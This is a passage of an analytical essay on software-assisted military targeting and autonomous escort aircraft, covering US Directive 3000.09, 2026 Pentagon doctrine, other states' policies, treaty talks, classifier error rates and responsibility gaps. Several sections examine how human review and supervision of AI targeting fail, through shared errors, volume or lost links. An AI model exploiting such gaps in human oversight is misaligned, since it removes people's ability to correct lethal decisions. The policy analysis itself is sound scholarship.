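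Vetting is much less strategic. Whether a photograph shows a fuel depot or a dairy is a factual question, though a wrong answer can have terrible results. A 2016 Pentagon manual warns that careless target development can have "negative strategic repercussions", according to FAS's *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*. Validation involves both factual and strategic questions. A program may be able to confirm that a building is where the file puts it, but whether destroying it would offend an ally or harden the other side's resolve is again a political question.

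Working groups then review the targets, and a board with legal and political advisers considers them. The commander can approve a target, reject it or suspend it until the staff have better intelligence. An approved target goes on the list sent to the air, land and sea components. Just before an attack, crews must still confirm that the object in front of them is the one on the list.

A machine that proposes targets doesn't automatically take over command. *Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Cherry, 2020) quotes the US military's definition of command and control as the exercise of authority and direction by a properly designated commander. Software has no such authority, and the NATO commander can refuse everything it proposes. Direction is less secure, because if the commander approves nearly all of a list that software compiled, the software largely determines where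 the forces go, even though a human signs every order.

Ekelhof describes political guidance as often very broad and vague. This makes the problem worse, because it leaves a lot of choice to whoever fills in the list. She also estimates that intelligence staff perform 85 to 90 per cent of targeting. Their work is the best suited to machine learning, because so much of it is sorting through images and signals. An air force could automate most of target development and still truthfully say that the commander makes the final decision.

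Sari finds that existing tools handle particular tasks and that none automates the whole process. He expects autonomous weapons to do only the late steps for the foreseeable future, such as matching an object to a profile that someone else has written, because an aircraft can't carry the processing power of a headquarters. The machine in Roff's problem is therefore more likely to be a computer in an office than an armed jet. An office computer is easier to overlook because the usual definitions of an autonomous weapon don't include software that only makes recommendations.

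The four tracks appeared too late for a formal target list, so the pilot escorting the tanker uses a shortened process that NATO calls dynamic targeting. But software may already have assessed which enemy units were likely to attack tankers, what aircraft they would fly and from which direction they would come. A pilot who sees four tracks that fit this prediction is primed to judge them hostile before looking at the evidence.

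### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on how the US armed forces choose targets. Bloomberg News reviewed the document, which is unclassified but not public, and described it in a report that NDTV republished. A new chapter on the future of targeting envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", in contrast to the current practice, in which a person initiates actions. According to the doctrine, the speed of war and rivals' progress may also require completely autonomous systems.

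"Initiates actions" could mean that software redirects a satellite to start a search, adds a building to a list, or orders an attack that goes ahead unless someone objects. A person monitoring the software gives up very little control over a search but can only veto an attack. Bloomberg's report doesn't specify which actions the doctrine refers to.

The same document warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. An appendix says that automation can't replace human thinking and that commanders are responsible for priorities, effects and timing whatever tool they use. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a person is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously.

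The official was describing present practice and the new chapter describes a possible future, so both can be accurate, but they are hard to combine as a policy. A court or a superior may hold a commander responsible for priorities that software has set, whether or not the commander has considered them. The more the software does before anyone is asked, the less likely the commander is to have considered them.

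The new doctrine also adds material on reducing harm to civilians. Bloomberg notes that the revision came weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike that killed an estimated 120 children at an elementary school beside a naval base in Minab, Iran. It is unclear whether the doctrine reflects lessons from that war. Some targeting experts hope more automation would help prevent such disasters, for example by checking each target against public maps and alerting a person to anything odd. This is a good use of software because the alert gives that person a reason to stop.

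### What an approval is worth

A person who approves a target can catch a mistake only with some evidence that the mistake hasn't already affected. If software picks a wrong target once in 100 times, a reviewer who catches four in five of its errors cuts the rate to one in 500, but only with independent evidence. Suppose that a share *s* of the errors also appears in everything the reviewer can consult, because the same software produced the map, the threat picture and the summary. The reviewer can't catch those. The rate of wrong attacks is then:

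0.01 × [*s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.2]

If half the errors are shared, the rate is 0.6 per cent. If nine in ten are shared, it is 0.92 per cent, hardly better than having no reviewer. The reviewer is equally diligent in all these cases, so training people to resist automation bias wouldn't help with the shared errors.

The new doctrine suggests that AI could corroborate information by comparing data from several platforms. This works if the platforms fail in different ways, as when two aircraft photograph a building from different angles. Two programs that read the same outdated file provide only one piece of evidence. Errors can also long predate the mission, because targeting systems learn from the records of earlier wars, which Responsible Statecraft points out include mistakes about who was a fighter. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from an advocacy group, warns that a model trained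 in one environment can be wrong with high confidence in another, and that operators can't be relied on to notice in time.

The other difficulty is the number of targets. Maven, the US military's main AI platform for targeting, could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards, according to the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). Processing a target doesn't necessarily lead to an attack. But reviewing each of the 5,000 for ten minutes would take 833 hours a day, or about 104 people working eight-hour shifts. With fewer people, either the software selects which targets people review carefully, or people review all of them only briefly.

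Jesse Crifasi, a retired US Army targeting officer, is more optimistic, arguing in *Targeting at Machine Speed* that the Army can use AI where it adds most and keep people central at the key decision points. That could work if the reviewer at each point can see the raw images and the candidates the software rejected, and can take the time to disagree. Otherwise, people may come to validate a model's logic when they should be challenging it, a risk Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Fecteau describes in *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle*. Witnesses made a similar point to Congress in September 2026, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

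Armed forces haven't settled what they expect of the person who approves an AI's recommendation. Australia's published doctrine doesn't set a standard for a commander who has less than 90 seconds to act on one, according to an article in The Cove, an Australian Army forum.

One practical standard would be the share of planted mistakes that a reviewer rejects in exercises, such as a proposal to strike the site of a former barracks where a school now stands. Testers should corrupt the threat picture as well as the final recommendation, whether they are testing a headquarters or the tanker's pilot. A pilot who rejects a bad proposal when the display contradicts it has shown some care. If the display contains the same error, the pilot can catch it only by getting evidence elsewhere, perhaps by sending an escort to look or radioing the airliner, and 80 seconds may be too short for either.

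## What states require of human control

US policy requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and sets out a procedure for approving weapons that select their own targets. It does not require a person to approve every lethal decision, although officials often describe it that way. Other countries that build uncrewed combat aircraft have policies that are about as flexible. In November 2026, the states in the international talks on autonomous weapons gave themselves two more years to write an instrument, without deciding whether it will be legally binding.

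### The US standard

The text of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 does not support the claim by Lieutenant Colonel Borger of the Air Force that it requires an operator to confirm each target and authorise the shot. The directive defines autonomous weapon systems, names the officials who may approve them, lists what those officials must check and exempts some systems from the check. These provisions would be unnecessary if the department had banned such weapons. The Air Force's promise about weapons release from collaborative combat aircraft goes beyond the directive.

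The standard is loose in three places. Weapons must be "designed to allow" human judgment, which is weaker than a duty to exercise it in each attack. The judgment can come from "commanders and operators", so a commander who planned the mission the night before might supply it. And the directive doesn't define "appropriate". In 2018 the United States told other governments that the appropriate level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

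Some of this flexibility is justified. A ship's defences may have six seconds to stop a missile, and if a rule required approval for each shot, the crew would have to break it or lose the ship. But the same wording also applies to an afternoon-long patrol, where a person would have time to decide.

The directive's narrower requirements do more to protect people. An autonomous weapon must complete its attacks within a time and an area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or ask the operator. An uncrewed escort that has lost its link can't ask, so it must end the attack. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original 2012 directive, points out in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the limit on area was new in 2023 and rules out weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. But the Pentagon set no maximum, so five minutes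 within 50 km and five hours within 500 km could both comply.

The operator's display must also show clearly which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. A button marked "protect" that hides a default setting for what counts as a threat would probably not meet this requirement.

The Pentagon's directive requires realistic testing against enemies who adapt. In 2012 the Pentagon required tests and training to "ensure" that a weapon worked as expected. Since 2023 they have only had to "provide sufficient confidence" that it will, which Scharre calls a softer requirement. The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives, but it gives no figure for that level.

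### Review by senior officials

Unless an exemption applies, an autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest US military officer, take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

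At the first review, the officials must verify that the design gives people room for judgment, keeps attacks within set limits and takes account of risks to anything that isn't a target. A preliminary legal review and plans for testing must also be ready. By the second review, the developers must have shown that the weapon, its display and its training work together, and that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it does something nobody intended.

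The list is demanding, but outsiders can't tell how often anyone has used it. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service report that found no weapon known to have gone through the senior review. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual weapons. No US weapon may have needed the review, or the reviews may have been secret.

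An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change so much that the first approval no longer covers them. This rule could matter a great deal for CCA because the Air Force wants to swap and update their mission software often. Each time, someone has to judge whether the change is substantial. A new target-selection program clearly would be, but 20 small updates might together change the weapon just as much without any one of them prompting a review.

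The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in urgent cases. Human judgment is still required after a waiver, but the reviewing officials don't check for it.

### The exemptions, applied to the tanker

Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review: those that apply only non-lethal force to equipment, semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode, and two kinds of autonomous weapon that a person supervises. The tanker's escorts could fall under either of the last two kinds.

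The first of these covers the defence of bases and vehicles with people aboard, such as the tanker. The weapon may select only "materiel" targets, which Scharre explains as objects such as aircraft, vehicles and missiles. The defence must be local and intercept attacks that are time-critical or so numerous that they could overwhelm the defender. The four tracks probably count as time-critical, because they may be able to shoot after 80 seconds. It is less clear that the defence is local, because a circle with a radius of 50 km covers about 7,900 square kilometres, three times the area of Luxembourg.

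The second exemption, which the Pentagon added in 2023, covers the defence of remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles. The targets must again be materiel, but Scharre notes that this exemption omits the conditions on local defence and time-critical or saturation attacks. So the air force has to show that the defence is local if the pilot orders the escorts to attack any fighter of a certain model that threatens the tanker, but not if the order is to attack any such fighter that threatens the escorts themselves. An escort 30 km ahead of the tanker, with a 50 km circle of its own, could attack fighters 80 km from the tanker. It is hard to justify an exemption that is more generous when the weapon protects a machine than when it protects a crew.

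The term "materiel" also offers less protection than it seems to. A crewed fighter is equipment, so the exemptions apparently let software select it as a target even though the shot may kill its crew. Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's stricter rule, neither exemption would cover the four fighters.

Both exemptions depend on supervision. The operator must be able to step in even "in the event of a weapon system failure", and the directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. An escort that keeps selecting targets after jamming cuts its link therefore doesn't seem to qualify for either. The table applies this reading to five orders.

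| Order | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Attack these four tracks | Semi-autonomous | No, if the aircraft has no autonomous mode |
| Attack any fighter of this model near the tanker, while the pilot watches | Operator-supervised | No, if the defence is local and the attack time-critical or overwhelming |
| Attack any fighter of this model that threatens the escorts, while the pilot watches | Operator-supervised | No |
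| Either of the last two orders, still in force after the link fails | Autonomous, without supervision | Yes |
| Search enemy airspace for fighters and attack them | Autonomous | Yes, because this isn't defence |

A weapon exempt from the review must still meet the human-judgment standard and pass its tests and legal review, and the Pentagon must record why it is exempt. The regional commander must then keep its use within the exemption unless given specific approval. If the Air Force buys the escorts as semi-autonomous aircraft, for example, a commander can't lawfully change a setting on the tablet to make them hunt targets on their own without that approval. This safeguard works only if someone at headquarters understands what the setting does.

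### The 2026 order to rewrite the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive and required it to review the text every year. As of late November, the Pentagon does not seem to have published a revision. It may be late, or it may have issued a revision without releasing it, so the 2023 version is the latest that outsiders can check.

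The memorandum gives some idea of what a revision might change. It directs national security agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, and two rounds of review by three senior officials could easily be seen as such a barrier. It doesn't mention the standard of human judgment over the use of force. It requires AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct it as needed. An escort would arguably meet that definition if its pilot watched it shoot down the wrong aircraft and then recalled the escort.

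The memorandum also places accountability for AI in the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators, as Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. Making commanders accountable for mistakes does not establish what they must know before an attack.

A week after the memorandum, Democratic senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes him doubting that anyone had adequately analyzed how the changes might endanger US troops. Tan, writing in July, accepted that the directive's definitions needed updating but opposed an overhaul.

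Ninety days is a short time to find out whether a looser rule would be safe, because the published flight tests contain almost no evidence on target identification, though it may be enough for the department to edit its own 24-page document. A standard that officials reopen every year is also a weak basis for aircraft that may serve for decades.

### The Senate's version

Five days after the memorandum, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence policy act that would write much of the existing policy into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Republican majority accepted language based largely on a Democratic bill. The draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, but it would also make the review process a legal requirement, so the Pentagon could no longer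 abolish it by editing a directive.

The draft gives the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" some content. A weapon would have to:

- allow human operators to supervise it;
- include a way to intervene or end an attack;
- have a fail-safe that enables manual control;
- give its controllers enough data to monitor it;
- keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets.

The last item could be the most useful. If an escort's software replaced track 2 with track 3 because track 3 was nearer, the record would show it, even if the pilot did not notice. A separate repository would collect reports of failures and near misses, which is how civil aviation learned to prevent many accidents.

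The supervision requirement would be stricter than the directive, which lets officials approve autonomous weapons that nobody supervises. How much stricter depends on whether a weapon must allow supervision only while its link works or throughout an attack. An escort whose link was jammed could still select targets under the first rule, but would have to hold fire under the second. Manual control also requires a link, so an aircraft's fail-safe would presumably have to be flying home. None of the five items would require a person to choose the target or approve the shot.

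The committee gave an important part of the checking to the Pentagon's operational testing office, which would have to ensure that weapons work in realistic conditions. The Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

The draft would also forbid using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, the only decision it would exclude machines from entirely.

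None of this was law in the autumn of 2026. The House and Senate still had to agree on a final act, and in October the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* treated the outcome as open. That article covered another section of the same draft, which would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems. The Pentagon had not waited for that section to become law either. On 30 September the defense secretary ordered staff to plan such a command by October 2027 and to try a new way of buying weapons that emphasises rapid testing and fielding.

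### Other countries that build these aircraft

The United Kingdom's 2022 policy doesn't rule out weapons that identify, select and attack targets, but it requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in them. People can supervise the system in real time or control it through limits they set before using it. A British pilot could therefore comply by supervising an area order or by setting the 50 km circle and the permitted model of fighter. The policy doesn't require a person to make any particular decision. The government was reportedly changing its position in 2026, so the 2022 wording may not be final.

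France distinguishes between fully and partially autonomous lethal weapons, which its defence ethics committee, an adviser to the armed forces minister, defined in 2021. France has renounced fully autonomous weapons, which can change their own rules of operation and attack without any assessment of the situation by military command. It allows partially autonomous weapons under safeguards. These can identify, classify and engage targets by themselves, but only after commanders have assessed the situation and set limits on time, space and conditions.

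An area order could be acceptable under the French rules, even though France has renounced fully autonomous weapons. An escort that fired on its own at a fighter 53 km away because it predicted that the commander would approve would break them. The rules usefully distinguish software that works within an order from software that changes it, but they leave open how old the commander's assessment may be.

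Germany has rejected lethal weapons that are entirely outside human control. Its 2021 coalition agreement called for an international ban on them, and at the Geneva talks Germany and France have argued for banning them and regulating other autonomous weapons. The word "entirely" means that such a ban would cover few weapons, since almost any weapon that takes off on a person's order is partly under human control.

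The most detailed German work concerns the Future Combat Air System, which France, Germany and Spain planned as a crewed fighter accompanied by uncrewed aircraft. Airbus and Fraunhofer FKIE, a German research institute, set up an expert panel to discuss the responsible use of technology in it. Researchers also developed a demonstrator to study how target-recognition software should present its findings to a person who has to decide. Most policies don't address this problem, although a pilot can exercise judgment only on what the screen shows. Neither the panel nor the demonstrator creates obligations for an air force.

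At the Geneva talks in 2019, Australia presented a "system of control" that begins with law and policy, continues through design, testing, training, rules of engagement and targeting, and ends with the assessment after an attack. Under this approach, no single decision has to stay with a person if the system as a whole provides enough control. Australia left the decision to fire to a person in the MQ-28's missile test, but the 2019 paper doesn't require that. The approach has the same weakness as Ekelhof's when targets appear without warning.

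China's definition of an unacceptable autonomous weapon is the narrowest of the five. Under the definition, which China presented in 2018 and repeated in 2022, an unacceptable weapon has all of these features: it is lethal, operates without human intervention throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills regardless of the conditions and targets, and expands its own abilities beyond what people expect. No air force would want such a weapon, because it would be useless as well as dangerous. An escort with a working abort command falls outside the definition because it can be stopped.

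In 2022 China also said that acceptable weapons can be highly autonomous but must stay under human control, and that people must be able to suspend them at any time. An escort aircraft that keeps fighting after it loses its link doesn't meet the five tests for an unacceptable weapon, but it isn't acceptable either, because nobody can suspend it. China's papers set no rule for weapons that are neither acceptable nor unacceptable, a category that includes most of the difficult cases in air combat.

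### The treaty talks

Governments discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

A group of government experts has been drafting elements of a possible instrument. Its 2024 and 2025 drafts used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combined the American term "judgment" with "control", the term many other states preferred. The ways to achieve it included limits on the types of target and on how long, where and on what scale a weapon operates. These limits would be more informative to the tanker's pilot than the phrase, and a tester can check a limit such as "attack only fighters, within 50 km, for five minutes".

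News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) reports that by the review conference in November 2026, the experts had reached consensus on elements of an instrument, but not on whether it would be binding. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed that the conference open negotiations on a binding agreement. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* puts the number of states in favour at 98.

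The United States and Russia opposed binding rules, according to Swiss radio and television, cited in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference agreed to "develop" an instrument instead. A News reports that the experts have two years to develop it and can recommend what legal force it should have, including making it a binding protocol.

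The change of verb matters because states that negotiate a treaty have accepted that they want one, while states that develop an instrument may end up with a list of good practices. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The UN secretary-general had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, said the mandate had been watered down. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those that people can't meaningfully control.

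The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity and urged states to act on a call to negotiate, which a UN General Assembly committee had approved in October with the support of 163 countries. That is many more than 98, partly because some UN members don't belong to the convention, and partly because a government can vote for negotiations on "an instrument" without promising to be bound by it.

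The Red Cross's 2021 position would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly or whose effects people can't predict. It proposes four kinds of limit on the rest. Targets should be objects that are military by nature, such as tanks or fighters. The weapon should operate for a limited time, in a limited area and on a limited scale. People should use it only where there are no civilians, and they should be able to supervise it and switch it off in time. An area order could satisfy these limits over an empty stretch of sea while the communications link works, but not beside an airliner route, or anywhere once jamming has cut the link.

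A text adopted by consensus needs the agreement of the United States and Russia, so it is unlikely to forbid much that either of them plans to do. States that want stricter rules could write their own treaty outside the convention, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. It would bind only the countries that joined, and the main builders of uncrewed combat aircraft might stay out. A treaty can still influence countries outside it if their allies refuse to take part in operations that break its terms.

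### Rules without a strategic level

The table shows what each rule's limits depend on. None of the rules reserves strategic decisions for people and leaves tactical ones to machines. The entries for the Senate and the Red Cross describe proposals.

| Source | What people must keep | What the limits depend on |
|---|---|---|
| US directive | An appropriate level of judgment over the use of force | Who selects the target, whether it is equipment, what the weapon defends |
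| US Senate committee | Supervision and a way to end an attack | The weapon's functions and records |
| United Kingdom | Involvement that suits the context | The context and the limits set beforehand |
| France | The assessment of the situation and the limits of the task | Whether software can change its own rules |
| Germany | Some control over every lethal weapon | Whether a weapon is entirely outside human control |
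| Australia | Enough control across the whole system | All stages from design to assessment |
| China | The power to suspend the weapon | Five features of the weapon |
| Red Cross | Supervision and the power to switch the weapon off | Target type, time, area, scale and the presence of civilians |

It makes sense that states' requirements omit the strategic level. A weapon inspector can find out whether software selects targets or whether an operator can stop it. The inspector would learn little from being told that the software's decisions are tactical, because doctrine classes nearly all of an armed aircraft's decisions that way.

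The French and Australian approaches come closest to the division, because both give weight to decisions that commanders make well before an attack. Neither treats high rank or an early decision as enough. The French approach requires a commander to have assessed the situation in which the weapon will act. A general who only decided to go to war has not assessed the situation of the four aircraft approaching the tanker.

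## Whether the division makes delegated targeting legitimate

A weapon can comply with a state's policy and still be used wrongly. The usual moral defence of delegated targeting is that dividing the decisions between people and machines keeps the attack in human hands. It has three premises:

1. A person decides whom to fight, where, and within what limits.
2. The machine only carries out that decision.
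3. An attack that carries out a person's decision belongs to that person.

Therefore the attack belongs to the person, even if software picked the target.

An attack can be attributed to a pilot and still be a crime, so this conclusion doesn't establish that the attack is legitimate. A defender of delegated targeting must also show that the pilot's decision settled everything a person must judge before killing. The track order, in which the pilot marks the four aircraft approaching the tanker, comes close to meeting this requirement. The area order, to attack any fighter of a certain model within 50 km, leaves open which aircraft will be attacked, who will be aboard and what they will be doing.

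### Which legal judgments people can make before flight

The main treaty on targeting, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, has three central rules. *Distinction* requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only military targets. It also protects combatants who have clearly surrendered or are too badly wounded to defend themselves. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. *Precautions* require attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, and to call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected or the harm would be excessive.

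These rules allow some attacks that will kill civilians, but they require someone to make judgments. People can settle only part of each judgment early.

| Judgment | What people can settle before flight | What depends on the moment |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a military target? | That enemy fighters are | Whether this track is an enemy fighter |
| What is the military advantage? | The usual value of protecting a tanker | Whether this aircraft still threatens it |
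| How much civilian harm is likely? | An estimate from normal air traffic | Whether an airliner has strayed into the area |
| Has the crew surrendered? | Which signals count | Whether the crew has given one |
| Should the attack stop? | The conditions for stopping | Whether they have arisen |

Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the loop*, argue that people can satisfy the rule of distinction by choosing where and when to use a weapon. They separate weapons that are unlawful in themselves, because nobody can aim them, from lawful weapons used unlawfully. Iraq's Scud missiles in the 1990–91 Gulf War were too inaccurate to fire lawfully at military targets in cities, but Iraq could have fired them lawfully at troops in open desert. By this reasoning, a commander may use a weapon that can't distinguish soldiers from civilians if no civilians are present, for example against tanks in a remote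 desert. The weapon must have limits that keep it inside that area. Schmitt and Thurnher think it arguably needs a time limit too, since few places are always free of civilians.

Schmitt and Thurnher also argue that the law can't demand more of autonomous weapons than of human-operated ones. Pilots regularly fire beyond visual range without knowing the other crew's state of mind, and nobody seriously claims that this makes their missiles unlawful. This reasoning supports an area order over an empty stretch of sea but also rules out some orders. They consider it clearly unlawful to use a weapon that can tell military from civilian aircraft with the relevant sensors switched off when civilians may be present. An escort that ignored civil transponder signals beside an airliner route would be a similar case.

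A commander could treat proportionality the same way, by setting a limit on the civilian harm that the software may risk for each type of target. But the right limit depends on the military advantage, which can change during the fight. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, points out that the acceptable harm depends on what the attack would achieve, whether it could be achieved another way, and whether the chance will come again. If a second tanker arrives, the first one matters less, and a limit set that morning may be too high. Sparrow found it hard to imagine a computer making these assessments without human-level intelligence. That doubt has held up less well than his point about changing facts, which applies to any decision made in advance, however capable the software.

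Enemark objects on principle in *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, his evidence to the UK Parliament. He argues that a sensor can detect the shape of a rifle but can't judge who is carrying it or why. He also argues that proportionality isn't arithmetic, because a human life and a military objective have no common unit. These are good objections to software that makes moral judgments itself. They don't fully answer Schmitt and Thurnher, who can reply that a person has made the judgment and the software only takes measurements. But they do show how much that person must know in advance, because an order to software has to describe the target by what sensors can measure, and the person must already be sure about everything else.

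The duty to call off an attack is also hard to fulfil in advance. If nobody is watching, nobody can notice that the attack should be called off, so it will stop only for reasons that somebody foresaw.

### Wood's defence

Nathan Wood makes a broader case for autonomous weapons in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, arguing that only people can attack. In his view, a weapon just carries out a process for the person who deployed it, much as a guided missile follows its program, so the legal question is whether that person chose lawfully.

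He illustrates this with an enemy command centre in a city. Five to ten civilians work inside, and he assumes that up to 20 civilian deaths would be proportionate. The attacker can use a guided bomb, which would kill everyone in the building, or a small armed drone that selects its own targets. The drone recognises uniforms reliably but sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol, so it will probably kill three to five civilians. Wood concludes that using the drone doesn't breach the rule of distinction. The attacker directs both weapons at the command centre, and the drone does less harm to civilians.

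Critics would say that the drone singles out the cleaner, while the bomb kills the cleaner only because the cleaner is near a target. Wood replies that a bomb can't distinguish between people at all, so it would be odd to forbid the weapon that sometimes can. This reply is convincing if these are the only two options. A third might be to have a person check each of the drone's targets, which the duty to take precautions would favour if it were feasible.

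The example is also easier than most air combat. The command centre is one known building that a person has studied, so the attacker can estimate who is inside. A pilot who gives an area order doesn't know which aircraft will enter the circle. Roff and Moyes's demand for a human legal judgment in each attack addresses this uncertainty. Wood's reasoning therefore supports the track order well, but it supports the area order only if the pilot can forecast what will enter the circle and how often the software will mistake other aircraft for fighters.

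### How often a good classifier is wrong

Suppose that the escorts' sensors follow 1,000 tracks over several days, and 20 of them are hostile. The software is a classifier, a program that sorts tracks into hostile and not hostile. It catches 99 per cent of the hostile aircraft and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest:

- hostile aircraft flagged: 20 × 0.99 = 19.8
- other aircraft flagged: 980 × 0.01 = 9.8

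The software flags about 30 aircraft, a third of them wrongly, because harmless aircraft are 49 times as common as hostile ones. A commander who hears that the software is "99 per cent accurate" might expect only one mistake in 100 shots.

If *h* is the share of tracks that are hostile, *d* the share of hostile tracks the software catches and *f* the share of other tracks it wrongly flags, then:

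share of flags that are wrong = *f*(1 − *h*) ÷ [*dh* + *f*(1 − *h*)]

The same software gives very different results in different skies:

| Hostile tracks in 1,000 | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 83% |
| 20 | 19.8 | 9.8 | 33% |
| 500 | 495.0 | 5.0 | 1% |

A program that performs well in a declared war, after airlines have stopped flying, could therefore be dangerous during a tense peace. A test result from one setting is little help in predicting performance in the other unless the testers report both error rates and the air force knows roughly how many hostile aircraft to expect. A human pilot with the same error rates would be wrong just as often.

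Real systems combine several cues, such as the radio challenge, civil transponder signals, and an aircraft's height, course, radar signature and emitted signals. This can make wrong flags much rarer. If a second cue had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, 19.6 hostile aircraft and 0.1 others would fail both checks. About one flag in 200 would then be wrong, though the system would also miss slightly more hostile aircraft.

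But errors often have a common cause. An electrical fault, for example, can disable an airliner's transponder and radio together. If the second cue also wrongly flags half of the aircraft that the first wrongly flags, 4.9 wrong flags remain beside the 19.6 right ones, and a fifth of all flags are wrong. An air force therefore needs to know how often its cues fail together, as well as how accurate each one is.

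The law requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt, but it doesn't define doubt as a percentage. An error rate of one in three is clearly too high for a shot at an aircraft with people aboard. One in 200 might be acceptable in open war if nothing suggests the aircraft is an airliner and no further check is feasible.

### Responsibility gaps

Sparrow argued in 2007 that some killings by autonomous weapons would leave nobody who could fairly be held responsible. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2016) quotes his example of an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly shown they want to surrender. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow rules out holding the designers responsible, because they built the machine to learn and act in ways they couldn't predict. He also rules out the commander, who couldn't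 control it and normally isn't to blame when a subordinate disobeys, and the machine itself, because it can't suffer punishment. Since the laws of war require someone to be responsible for such killings, he concludes that it is wrong to use weapons that will routinely cause them.

Simpson and Müller answer with the case of child soldiers. A child may be too young to bear full responsibility for a killing, but the adults who armed the child and led the attack are responsible. Similarly, it is negligent to let a learner driver drive alone. A commander who uses an almost competent machine remains responsible for what it does. This is a good reply to Sparrow, because a commander who knows that a weapon is unpredictable can choose not to use it.

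They accept that a smaller gap remains. If engineers build a bridge to the proper standard and an exceptional flood destroys it, perhaps nobody is to blame. They call the required reliability a *tolerance level* and argue that an autonomous weapon could have one too, such as no more than one non-combatant attacked for every 100 combatants. Public authorities would regulate the weapon, engineers would build it to the required level, and commanders would use it only under the conditions for which it was designed. If all three did their jobs, some wrongful deaths could still occur without anyone being to blame.

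That would permit far too much if officials could choose any level they liked, so Simpson and Müller set two conditions. The weapon must expose civilians to less risk than an all-human force would, and the risk must be as low as technology allows. They also reject policies that save lives overall by putting some people in greater danger. They accept that the attacker's own soldiers may gain more safety than civilians do, as long as the civilians gain some.

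The published flight tests don't show whether combat aircraft meet the first condition. The answer also depends on whether the air force measures risk per patrol or over the whole campaign. Suppose software is half as likely as a pilot to shoot down an airliner on any given patrol, but cheaper aircraft let the air force fly three times as many patrols. Each patrol is then safer, but airline passengers face 50 per cent more risk over the campaign. Simpson and Müller's reasoning supports measuring risk over the campaign, because a passenger has no reason to care how many patrols the danger is spread across.

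Command responsibility only partly fills the gap. Under this doctrine, as set out in the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, commanders can be liable for crimes by their forces if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine applies only if a subordinate committed a crime, which software can't do. A prosecutor could charge the commander over the order itself, but most war crimes require intent or knowledge, so a commander who was merely careless in giving an area order might go unpunished.

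Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, considers a simpler rule, under which commanders would answer for their machines much as they generally answer for their units. This would give them a strong reason to use such weapons only when they were confident of the result. But he thinks the rule would arguably be unfair if the weapon malfunctioned through no fault of the commander. He also notes that no individual was held accountable for the Patriot system's attacks on allied aircraft in 2003. Autonomy could make this problem more common, though it didn't create it. A government can at least compensate victims without convicting anyone, as the United States agreed to do over Iran Air 655.

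### Whether the pilot in the team can fairly be blamed

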